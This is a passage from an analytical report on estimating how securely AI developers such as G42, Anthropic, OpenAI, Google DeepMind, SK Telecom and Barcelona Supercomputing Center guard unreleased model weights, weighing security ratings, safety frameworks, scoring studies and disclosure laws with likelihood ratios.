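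These error rates are impressive, but most flagged organisations would still have no incident. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 organisations have an incident in a year. The model would flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980. Only 16% of the 116 flagged organisations would have an incident. That is about eight times the average risk, and the likelihood ratio is 9. Even so, it would be wrong to call all 116 insecure. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the same problem in monitoring network traffic, where even a small false alarm rate produces a huge number of false alarms.

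Among the 884 unflagged organisations, the chance of an incident would be about 0.2%. But the model was forecasting only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and most thefts of weights would probably stay hidden, so the low figure is not strong evidence of safety.

Later studies support the general approach but do not make it much more precise for this purpose. In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) analysed 3.2 billion BitSight measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations from 2015. They claim only that the resulting measures "may be related" to overall security posture, and one of the three researchers worked at BitSight. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) tested three models by ranking firms from highest to lowest predicted risk and counting how many breached firms appeared near the top. All three models did significantly better than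 guessing. The model that used both suppliers' security ratings and features of the firm's supply chain noticeably outperformed the simplest one overall, but not among the highest-ranked firms, which an assessor would most want to identify correctly.

*Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) notes that security-rating companies keep their scoring logic secret from customers, and it builds a separate model to estimate how much a given repair would raise a score. It also notes that the number of applicable checks varies between organisations. A laboratory with three public servers and a university with thousands could therefore have the same score for very different reasons.

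### Isolated clusters and university networks

An internet scan can reach only computers that respond over the public internet. A well-designed training cluster keeps its storage and processors behind a login server, or has no outside connection at all, like the enclaves in the draft SL5 standard. From outside, an isolated cluster looks the same as one whose storage is open to every employee behind the company firewall. A rating based on scans also can't detect an insider copying files to a memory stick. A good score is therefore very little evidence that unreleased checkpoints on such a cluster would resist an OC3 attacker (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

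University networks cause the opposite problem, because too much is visible. Students bring their own laptops, researchers run their own servers, and a rating company may attribute all of them to one organisation. If a university network has 30,000 devices and one in 500 is infected, a rating company could see signs of 60 infections even if none are on the supercomputer. Dividing by the number of devices doesn't help, since the result would still mostly reflect students' laptops. Barcelona Supercomputing Center is partly owned by a university, so an assessor should check whether its score includes any university addresses. SK Telecom's score could be distorted even more if it included infected devices belonging to mobile customers.

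Similarly, a commercial laboratory's score can be too good because its cloud provider may be responsible for much of what the scan measures.

Before using any score, the assessor should ask the rating company which internet addresses it covers and compare them with the custody map. Suppose the score covers only the developer's own servers, and that poor scores go to 20% of developers whose public servers would resist an OC2 attacker and 40% of the rest. If the assessor initially put the chance that this developer's public servers would resist such an attacker at 50%, a poor score lowers it to 33%. If most of the addresses belong to a university, the same score might justify a likelihood ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.5, which lowers the estimate only to 47%.

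A detail behind the score can be more useful than the score. For example, an outdated login server for the training cluster would be direct evidence about a route to the weights, even if the developer's overall score was excellent. The assessor should report such a finding to the developer privately and record how long the developer takes to fix it.

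## Weighing developers' own security statements

Job adverts and internet scans rarely reveal anything about the storage that holds unreleased model weights. Some developers describe that storage in a safety framework, a public policy on how a company manages the most severe risks from its models. Frameworks are among the few public documents that directly discuss weight theft. But the companies that write them want to look secure, so an assessor has to decide how much to believe.

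### Promises, described controls and confirmed controls

A developer could make three kinds of statement about the same security measure. "We will require two people to approve access to our weights" is a promise, while "Two people must approve access to our weights" describes a control. The developer could also report outside confirmation of the control by saying that a named firm tested the rule on its main storage cluster in March and found that it worked.

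A developer can make a sincere promise and still fail to keep it if the budget shrinks or the engineer in charge leaves. Falsely describing a current control is riskier for the developer, because some of the staff who read the description will know it is false. Outside confirmation is the strongest evidence, provided the developer names the tester, the system and the date. Without the tester's name, nobody can judge whether the tester was competent and independent.

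The following table gives invented shares for the claim that a developer's unreleased checkpoints would resist an OC3 attacker. The starting estimate for the claim is 20%.

| Strongest statement | Share of developers that would resist | Share of the rest | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 80% | 65% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Described control | 60% | 35% | 1.7 | 30% |
| Control confirmed by a named outsider | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |

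The assessor uses only the ratio for the strongest statement, because a developer with a confirmed control has usually also promised and described it. Confirmation has the highest ratio because a badly protected developer would struggle to get it.

Small differences in wording can move a statement down the ranking. For example, "Measures may include background checks" doesn't commit the developer to any checks. It helps to copy each sentence about weights into a list and mark its verb. It also helps to record the document's version, because companies often revise these policies.

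### G42's framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. According to G42's summary, the safeguards a model needs depend on how dangerous its capabilities are, with biological weapons and cyberattacks as the main concerns. The framework has four "security mitigation levels" for protecting weights and sensitive data.

| G42's level | What the summary lists | Nearest match in RAND's scale |
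|---|---|---|
| 1 | No significant security risk; open release possible | None, because the weights may be public |
| 2 | Access controls, red-teaming (staged attacks) and adversarial simulations | Parts of SL2; SL3 if an elite outside team does the testing |
| 3 | Encryption, multi-party access controls and zero-trust architecture | Encryption fits SL2; multi-party access is closer to SL3 |
| 4 | "Maximum security measures" | Impossible to say |

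G42's level numbers resemble RAND's, but its Level 3 does not match RAND's SL3. RAND already expects managed encryption keys at SL2, and its SL3 includes an insider threat programme, which does not appear in G42's summary. Zero-trust architecture, in which the network checks every request, even one from inside, is sound in principle, but companies vary widely in how rigorously they apply it. Level 4 is labelled "Maximum Fortress" but lists no controls, so nothing G42 did or failed to do could contradict it.

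The summary doesn't specify which attackers each level should stop or which level applies to any particular model. The four levels are therefore promises about how G42 would treat certain kinds of model, even though they are written as a list of controls. Level 1 would suit the Jais versions that anyone can download. If G42 has a more capable unreleased model, the most important missing fact is which level applies to it.

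G42 names two outside organisations that assess AI risks and companies' safety policies, SaferAI and METR, as collaborators on the framework, but helping to write a policy is different from checking that a company follows it. The governance board overseeing the framework isn't an outside check either. G42 introduced its four members as the company's chief responsible AI officer, head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI.

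G42's promises with deadlines are more useful because outsiders can check whether it kept them. Its plan schedules basic security protocols for the first six months, red-teaming exercises for the next six, and outside collaboration after that. If the plan started in February 2025, the third phase was due to begin in February 2026. G42 also promised annual external reviews. The first was due by about the same time, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place.

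G42 promises "a transparency report" in the press release and one every year in the website summary. Neither document commits it to publishing the external reviews, so G42 could keep its word on reviews without the public learning anything. A missing transparency report would be a clearer failure. If 60% of companies that had carried out such a framework would have published a report by late 2026, compared with 10% of those that hadn't, and a search would find 80% of published reports, then finding none would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.57. That would lower an initial 50% estimate that G42 had carried out its framework to 36%.

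It would be quicker to ask G42 directly which security level applies to its most capable unreleased model, how long it has applied, and who outside the company has checked. If G42 completed an external review in 2025 or 2026, it should be able to name the reviewer.

### Anthropic

Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 to the whole industry for some models, but has not committed to reaching it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, includes a table with one column for the company's own plans and another for its industry-wide recommendations. SL4 appears only among the recommendations, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

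For models that can help make weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3 protections" (AI Safety Level 3) against misuse and theft. The policy describes the security part only as "a number of noteworthy security controls", so an assessor has to look for details in other Anthropic publications. For models that automate research, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. This would address the insider problem that RAND introduces at SL3, but Anthropic has only promised to do it.

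Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised more. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original was built on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards against theft if a model became capable enough. Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if it paused while less careful rivals continued. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second justification for the change, that the old rules rewarded Anthropic for not declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Both arguments are reasonable, but the change leaves outsiders with a weaker promise. It is not evidence that Anthropic's existing controls became weaker.

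The new policy may produce better evidence in other ways. Anthropic will set public security goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and will openly grade its progress on them. Admitting a missed goal would be more informative than making another promise, because companies rarely report failures that didn't happen. Anthropic also plans to publish risk reports and, at the research automation threshold, have at least one independent outsider review them. A review could confirm a control on the weights if the reviewer examined the storage, not just the report's reasoning, and the relevant findings were not redacted.

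Anthropic revised version 3 of its policy four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a quotation from the policy without a version number may not match the current text.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes controls on model weights in more detail than Anthropic's or Google's framework does. According to the framework, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, and keeps detailed access logs. Only authorised staff can reach the weights through a software interface, and the system limits the rate of access. OpenAI also says it screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default.

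Several of these controls resemble those in RAND's SL3, although OpenAI names no RAND level. OpenAI does not say how strong the controls are, which can matter more than whether they exist. For example, a company could truthfully describe its access as "rate limited" whether the limit was 100 kilobytes per second or one gigabyte per second, but the higher limit would hardly delay a thief. OpenAI also writes that it "may" monitor and log the process of granting access, which is weaker than its statement about access to the weights themselves.

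OpenAI cites penetration tests, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification as outside confirmation, but it names no auditor here, and the public scopes of its certificates don't mention weight storage. The statements about weights are therefore described controls. The framework is also undated. It refers to a California law passed in September 2025, so it was written after that, but a reader can't tell whether a control was in place on a particular day.

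### Google DeepMind

Of the three, only Google assigns RAND-based security levels to its own list of dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which also covers Google DeepMind's models, recommends "security level 2+" for models that give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The framework recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

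Google explains these choices, so readers can assess its reasons. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks. It still recommends only level 2+, because automated defences could limit the damage and stronger security would slow innovation. Someone more worried about theft by states could accept all of these points and still choose level 4.

The commitment has two wide exceptions. Google may approve a model that lacks the recommended security if it judges the existing protection adequate, for instance because that protection matches what others apply to similar models. It may also approve one if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. If several developers used the first exception, they could all stay below the recommended level by citing one another's security as justification.

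Google's framework adopts RAND's goals and principles but lists measures that each level "may include", such as dedicated insider risk teams at 2+, so Google's level 3 doesn't mean that it applies every measure on RAND's list for SL3. Google adds that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. The framework doesn't state which level currently protects any Gemini model's weights, so "Google is at SL3" would be a misreading.

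| Developer | RAND level mentioned | What the level means there | Strongest statement about weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SL4 | A recommendation to the industry | Promise to maintain or improve existing protections |
| OpenAI | None | Not applicable | Described controls on encryption, approval, access and staff |
| Google | 2+, 3 and 4 | Recommendations by capability, with exceptions | Testing of its general security infrastructure, and measures that "may" apply |
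| G42 | None in the summary; its own four levels | Not applicable | Promises for each class of model |

In this table, the company that mentions no security level gives an assessor the most information to check, even though a company that mentions a high level can easily seem more secure.

### What the scoring studies measure

Several groups have scored companies' public statements. The scores save an assessor a great deal of reading, but most measure something other than the security of model weights.

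*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest. It scores the 16 companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024, dividing the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these concern model weights and cover whether a company has security practices for the weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

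Companies earned points only for evidence they had published themselves by 31 December 2024, not for leaks or news reports. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. OpenAI came first overall with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies averaged 17% on model weight security, and 11 scored zero.

The text also gives an average of 22.9% for weight security, which can't be right. Sixteen companies with three indicators each could earn 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and eleven companies earned none. The other two, Amazon and Google, scored above zero but below the top three, so they earned one point each. The total is eight points, or 16.7%. An average of 22.9% would need 11 points, but the five companies that scored could have earned at most ten, because none received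 full marks. The higher figure may come from an earlier round of scoring.

A zero in this study means that a company published too little, not that its security is poor. Wang and colleagues accept that secrecy can protect weights, but argue that because at least one company met each indicator, others could probably publish more without helping attackers. Some of the zeros are also less alarming than they look, because the commitment covers unreleased weights and several of the companies develop few models of their own.

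The scores are also nearly two years old. OpenAI did not get the point for an insider threat programme, but it might now, because its current framework describes staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. None of the 16 is a state-backed developer, although an assessor could ask the same three questions about one. G42's summary mentions multi-party access controls at Level 3, but a strict scorer would give no point for them without evidence that G42 applies them to a model.

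*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) does include G42. It scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%. The low scores therefore partly reflect a demanding standard, but even Anthropic left out much that its competitors included.

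Protection against theft is one of three kinds of measure under "risk treatment", alongside safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21%. A company could raise this score by writing more about misuse, without improving the security of its weights or describing it better. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

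G42's overall score is between 8% and 34%, which is not very informative. It scored 25% for having an executive responsible for risk, the same as Microsoft and Cohere and higher than most of the others, since the median was zero. Stelling and colleagues published a reason for each of their 780 scores, so an assessor interested in G42, or in the Korean internet company Naver, should look up the rows on protection against theft instead of comparing totals. SK Telecom and Barcelona Supercomputing Center are not among the 12 developers scored.

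Stelling and colleagues may also have a conflict of interest, because they did the work at SaferAI, which G42 names as a collaborator on its framework. An evaluator might be generous to a policy it had helped with, or might judge it more harshly to avoid seeming to favour it. Readers can check for both in the published reasons.

The most recent scores are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Mistral came last with an F. The index does not cover G42, SK Telecom or Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

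None of the 37 indicators specifically covers the security of model weights. The nearest is again "Risk Treatment". In the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) discussed OpenAI's security controls together with its training of models to refuse dangerous requests and its monitoring of users. It noted that OpenAI's other framework, the Preparedness Framework, did not specify security measures at RAND's levels. The experts grade whole groups of indicators and choose their own weightings, so nobody can work out a separate grade for security.

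Mistral's F grade should therefore have almost no effect on an estimate of how well it guards its unreleased weights. The panel mainly wanted Mistral to publish a full safety framework, engage seriously with existential risk and do better on safety benchmarks. A developer could fail on all three and still have excellent server security. Even among companies with detailed public positions, the institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match how the companies behaved. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

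### Outside opinions on a laboratory's level

Security specialists sometimes guess a laboratory's RAND security level. These guesses can be well informed, but an assessor should record them as opinions and ask what the specialist has seen. A former employee may know the systems well, but only as they were two years ago. A consultant may have tested one service and know nothing about the research cluster. Specialists who agree may be repeating the same conference talk, in which case the assessor should count their opinions as one.

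Even experts with full access could disagree about a developer's security level, since those RAND interviewed disagreed about what the top levels require. An estimate is more useful with a reason, such as "any researcher can copy a checkpoint without approval", because others can check the reason without relying on the estimate.

A developer that relies on current commercial AI chips can't meet the draft standard for SL5, the top of the scale, whatever it promises in its framework, because of the shortcomings that Thiergart and colleagues found in those chips. This doesn't help to decide whether a developer is at SL2 or SL4.

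### What the law requires developers to disclose

American laboratories' statements are no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53, the law OpenAI cites, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, which must cover how they secure unreleased weights against theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. The law applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is aimed at much the same group.

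According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework in California can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law fully covers, though the damage to its reputation might be greater. The penalty makes an outright lie riskier, but it also gives lawyers a reason to replace "we log all access" with "access may be logged", which is too vague to violate. If a company must publish a framework, the fact that it has one is almost no evidence of its security, and an assessor should look only at what the framework commits to.

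The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose chapter on safety and security requires them to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people involved in drafting the chapter call it the best framework of its kind in the world. They also want the Commission to review and update it regularly.

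The code seems to have affected what companies write. OpenAI's headings include "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", and Google uses the same unusual phrase. Both probably took it from the code. But the public doesn't see everything that regulators see. OpenAI describes its published framework as a summary of the one it maintains under the code. The European Commission sent information requests on 29 August 2026, and the replies are not public either.

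### Whether these laws reach state-backed developers

State ownership doesn't exempt a developer from the AI Act, which defines providers to include public authorities and agencies. The Act doesn't cover models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For most state-backed developers, though, the computing threshold determines which of the Act's obligations apply.

SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for about 73 days on at most 1,536 H200 processors. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If the run achieved 40% of that speed, it used about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 39% of the European threshold of 10²⁵. Lower-precision arithmetic could double the speed, but the total would still be below the threshold. The planned run for A.X K2, with 512 B200 processors for 70 days, would use about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations if it also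 achieved 40% of its processors' full speed.

The successor could exceed the European threshold. If SK Telecom trained a single model on about 1,000 state-supplied B200 processors for six months, at 40% of full speed, it would use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still only a seventh of the Californian threshold. The AI Act covers foreign developers that make a model available in the EU, and offering it as a free download may be enough. SK Telecom might then have a legal duty in Europe to protect the model before California could require its framework.

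Barcelona Supercomputing Center's ALIA-40b is almost certainly below both thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, ALIA-40b, with 40.4 billion parameters, would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, more than developers have used for almost any open model of its size. G42's position relative to the thresholds depends on whether it has trained a much larger model than those it has released.

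The AI Act's lighter rules for general-purpose models below the threshold cover documentation, copyright and training data, but do not require developers to describe how they protect weights. The lack of such a description from Barcelona is therefore no evidence against the centre, though the same lack at a developer above the threshold would be a serious warning sign.

Some companies also answer questions voluntarily through the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme for developers of advanced AI. We have not confirmed whether any state-backed developer has submitted a report. A search for one should use the legal name on the custody map, since the parent company may have filed it.

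A ministry negotiating with a state-backed developer can ask for more information than the law requires. OpenAI's framework provides four suitable headings: protection of unreleased weights, access through software interfaces, insider threats, and outside testing. Under each, the ministry can ask which system the answer covers, when the control came into use and who outside the organisation has tested it. A developer that can answer only the first two questions has only described its controls, so the ministry could offer to pay for an independent test.

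## Comparing a state-backed developer with a commercial laboratory

Proxies for a developer's security, such as a certificate, job adverts, an audit report and the developer's own statement, rarely agree. Likelihood ratios can combine them into a single estimate for a given claim. Comparing two developers is harder because they usually differ in what they protect, who examines them and what they must disclose.

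### Combining the proxies for one laboratory

The claim in this example is that a laboratory's unreleased checkpoints would resist an OC2 attacker, a capable individual on a small budget. All the numbers are invented. The assessor starts with a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, and has three pieces of evidence. A certificate whose scope covers the checkpoint storage has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Adverts for security staff have a ratio of 1.3, and an adverse audit report has a ratio of 0.4. The new odds are:

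(2 ÷ 3) × 1.5 × 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52

Odds of 0.52 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.52 ÷ 1.52, or 34%. The certificate and the adverts together almost double the odds, but the audit report more than halves them, so the final estimate is lower than the starting one.

This calculation assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. But a laboratory that wants a certificate may hire security staff in order to pass the audit, in which case the adverts and the certificate both result from the same programme. The assessor should then count the programme once, by keeping the certificate's ratio, which is larger, and dropping the staffing ratio. This gives odds of 0.4, or 29%. If the two overlap only partly, the staffing ratio might be 1.1, which would give 31%.

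The ratios are judgements, so the assessor should also check how much the answer depends on them. The table shows the answer after changing one input at a time, then several together.

| Input | Main value | Range tried | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 40% | 25% to 55% | 21% to 49% |
| Certificate | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2 | 28% to 41% |
| Staffing | 1.3 | 1 to 1.7 | 29% to 40% |
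| Audit report | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 21% to 51% |
| All three ratios | As above | All lowest to all highest | 13% to 64% |
| All three ratios and the starting estimate | As above | All lowest to all highest | 7% to 77% |

The last range overstates the method's uncertainty, since an assessor is unlikely to be wrong about everything in the same direction. Still, reporting "34%" alone would suggest far more precision than there is. The assessor can also use the table to decide what to do next. The starting estimate and the audit report matter most, so an hour checking whether the auditors looked at the checkpoint storage is more useful than a day counting adverts.

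### Weighting, gaps and averages

Statisticians have long ranked countries on things like competitiveness by combining unlike measurements into a single score, called a composite indicator. The main guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre. It describes weights, including equal weights, as essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them.

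Likelihood ratios are also weights. If the assessor takes their logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the three ratios in the example become +0.41, +0.26 and −0.92. Their advantage is that each rests on a claim about how often secure and insecure developers would produce the evidence, which is much easier to dispute than a statement that certificates deserve "20% of the score".

The handbook's warnings about double counting apply here. If two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, its combined weight is w₁ + w₂. An assessor who gives equal weight to ISO 27001, SOC 2, a government certificate and an audit report has given certificates three quarters of the score, perhaps without meaning to. Giving more weight to the indicators with the best data causes a different problem, because it favours facts that are easy to collect. For example, job adverts are easier to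 count than copies of a checkpoint, although the number of copies matters more to an attacker.

Averaging scores is especially risky in security. If one laboratory scores 9 out of 10 for its network, staff and buildings but 1 for control over copies of the weights, and another scores 6 on all four, the first has the higher average, 7 against 6, although it would be easier to steal from. The OECD notes that a geometric average, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, reduces how far strengths can offset weaknesses. It would rank the two laboratories correctly, giving the first 5.2 and the second 6, but 5.2 is still too high for a laboratory with so little control over copies of its weights.

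An assessor who uses likelihood ratios can make the same mistake. A favourable certificate can reasonably offset an unfavourable audit if both concern the same storage, but good security at the front gate doesn't offset a badly protected storage account. The assessor should therefore estimate the security of each route to the weights separately and rate the developer's overall security no higher than the lowest estimate.

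Most methods for filling gaps in evidence assume that data are missing at random, and the handbook warns that no statistical test can establish whether data are missing because of what they would reveal. Security data are often missing for that reason. SK Telecom found malware in 2022 and did not report it, so that fact was missing because it was damaging. A developer at SL4 may also publish nothing, because discretion is part of its protection. Filling G42's gaps with an average of the other developers would therefore invent evidence. The handbook advises modelling the reason for a gap explicitly, which an assessor does by assigning a likelihood ratio to the developer's silence.

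### The five developers side by side

The marks below show whether each proxy should raise or lower the estimated probability that a developer's own systems would resist an OC2 attacker in late 2026. "Silent" means that there is no evidence, which may change the estimate slightly. An asterisk means that there is none because no one searched for it, in which case the estimate doesn't change.

| Proxy | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | G42 | SK Telecom | Anthropic | OpenAI |
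|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Favourable: basic ENS, renewal unconfirmed | Silent: no current one found | Adverse: breached network lacked one | Favourable: commercial products | Favourable: API and business products |
| Audit office reports | Silent* | Silent* | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Disclosed breaches | Silent | Silent | Adverse: mobile network | Silent* | Adverse: internal messaging, 2023 |
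| Security staffing | Favourable, barely: one junior post | Favourable: eight adverts | Silent* | Favourable: 23 adverts | Silent* |
| Public tenders | Favourable, barely: guards and firewall | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Security ratings | Silent* | Silent* | Silent* | Silent* | Silent* |
| Own security statements | Silent | Favourable: promises | Silent* | Favourable: promises | Favourable: described controls |

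SK Telecom's adverse mark for certificates comes from an order by South Korea's data protection commission. MLex (2025) reports that the commission told the company to obtain ISMS-P certification for the affected telecoms networks and systems, which implies that no such certificate covered them. The commission issued the order because of the breach, so the company's two adverse marks have the same cause and an assessor should count them as one.

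The table is better used to find rows in which two developers have comparable evidence than to rank developers by total score. Subtracting the adverse marks from the favourable ones would put Barcelona level with Anthropic on 3, followed by G42 on 2, OpenAI on 1 and SK Telecom on −2. But Barcelona's score would depend on a guarding contract and a junior vacancy, and OpenAI would rank below G42 because a newspaper had reported a breach at OpenAI. Sorting evidence into a few categories also discards most of the information about how strong it is, according to the OECD handbook.

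### Which pairs an assessor can rank

An assessor can test a provisional ranking of two developers by setting each likelihood ratio to the end of its plausible range that favours the lower-ranked developer. The ranking stands only if the order stays the same. This is a basic form of what the OECD handbook calls sensitivity analysis. The test uses the same starting estimate for both developers unless there is evidence for a difference.

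Anthropic and OpenAI both pass this test against G42 on the claim that their customer-facing servers would resist an OC2 attacker. From a starting estimate of 50%, a relevant certificate with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises Anthropic's estimate to 67%. OpenAI gets the same increase, but it has also had known breaches. These affected its internal messaging and a supplier rather than the customer-facing servers, so a further ratio of 0.9 seems enough, which brings its estimate to 64%. For G42, the assessor needs a ratio for finding no current certificate. If 80% of developers whose servers would resist hold a certificate, compared with 40% of other developers, and a search misses 40% of existing certificates, the ratio is 0.68 and G42's estimate falls to 41%.

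The assessor next makes the strongest reasonable case for G42. The certificate's ratio falls to 1.3, and the failed search gets no weight because the certificate may be in the name of Core42, G42's cloud company. Anthropic is then at 57%, OpenAI at 54% and G42 at 50%. The order is the same, but the margins are small, and it could change if G42 emailed a copy of a certificate. Anthropic's position also depends on what a search for its own breaches finds, and that search should be done before anyone relies on the ranking.

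OpenAI and Barcelona both fail the test on the claim that their unreleased weights would resist an OC3 attacker. Each starts with a 20% probability that the claim is true. OpenAI describes relevant controls (a likelihood ratio of 1.7) but has had several incidents (perhaps 0.8), which together raise its probability to 25%. Barcelona's basic rating suggests that it has not prepared for such an attacker (0.68), which lowers its probability to 15%. But if OpenAI's ratios were 1.3 and 0.6 and Barcelona's were 0.9, OpenAI would be at 16% and Barcelona at 18%. The evidence favours OpenAI, but not strongly enough to rank the two.

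| Pair | Claim | Can an assessor rank them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI, and G42 | Customer-facing servers would resist OC2 | Yes, with G42 lower, by a narrow margin |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Customer-facing servers would resist OC2 | No, because their certificates are too similar |
| Anthropic or OpenAI, and Barcelona | Unreleased weights would resist OC2 | No, because only Barcelona's certificate probably covers the training cluster, and only at the basic level |
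| OpenAI and Barcelona | Unreleased weights would resist OC3 | No, though the evidence leans towards OpenAI |
| SK Telecom and any of the others | Unreleased weights would resist OC2 or OC3 | No, until someone establishes what its AI laboratory shares with the mobile network |
| G42 and Barcelona | Unreleased weights would resist OC2 | No, because no evidence about G42 concerns the systems that hold them |

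An assessor should not translate any of these results into RAND security levels. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, notes that laboratories' actual levels are not stated publicly and offers only the speaker's personal estimate.

### What distorts the comparison

Leading American laboratories attract investigators that other developers do not. The Washington Times (2024) reported on an inquiry by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, which spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other leading laboratories. Gladstone heard of staff working on their laptops at Starbucks and of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. To protect its sources, Gladstone refused to link problems to particular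 laboratories, so none of this can go in the table.

The findings should still lower the estimate for each laboratory a little. If a finding would lower a named laboratory's estimate from 40% to 21%, but is equally likely to concern any of four laboratories, each one's estimate falls to about 35%. Gladstone's technology chief also said that security was "far lower" at smaller laboratories. If he is right, the laboratories that received bad publicity may be more secure than most of those that didn't. Without a similar inquiry at G42 or Barcelona, an assessor can't tell whether staff there also work on laptops in cafés.

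One insider told Gladstone about a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared in China. That absence does not rule out theft, since a spy who steals a model has strong reason to keep it out of public rankings.

Different disclosure duties affect how much is known about each breach, as well as how many breaches are known. Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) describes a three-month investigation by the data protection commission, which found that 25 types of data had leaked. According to MLex, the commission also found that the company had stored the authentication keys of SIM cards in plain text and neglected security updates. Claims Journal's *Korea’s Cyber Regulator Slaps Hefty Fine on SK Telecom* (2025) quotes the commission's chairman as saying that SK Telecom had been "in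 a vulnerable state for quite a long time". OpenAI's 2023 breach led to no comparable public findings. An assessor who reads both records will form a worse opinion of SK Telecom, partly because its record is more detailed.

The size of the fine is a poor measure of insecurity. The Korea Times' *SK Telecom fined $97 mil. over April data breach* (2025) notes that it far exceeded earlier fines, which raised questions about the regulator's consistency. SK Telecom has since challenged the fine in court. A fairer comparison would include only incidents that both companies would have had to disclose, such as leaks of customers' personal data, but it would have little to do with model weights.

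Even if Barcelona and OpenAI held the same certificate with the same scope, it would probably reveal nothing about some of the security measures that RAND lists. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and guidelines. They found no detailed standard for several measures, including monitoring how systems interact with the model weights, staging attempts to steal the weights, and using four independent layers of security.

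Developers also have models of different sizes to protect. SK Telecom (2025) reports that A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint would take up about 1.04 terabytes, compared with 81 gigabytes for an ALIA checkpoint. If transfers were limited to 100 kilobytes per second, a thief would need 120 days to copy the larger file and a little over nine days to copy the smaller one, so the same limit would protect A.X K1 far more than ALIA.

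It is even harder to compare how well developers protect research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that algorithmic insights, unlike weights, are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. They identify 44 attack vectors for insights, compared with RAND's 38 for weights. The intruder who read OpenAI's internal messages took information of this kind. Barcelona and SK Telecom publish technical reports on their models, so they may have fewer secret methods to protect. A comparison should specify whether it covers weights or insights, since a developer may protect one much better than the other.

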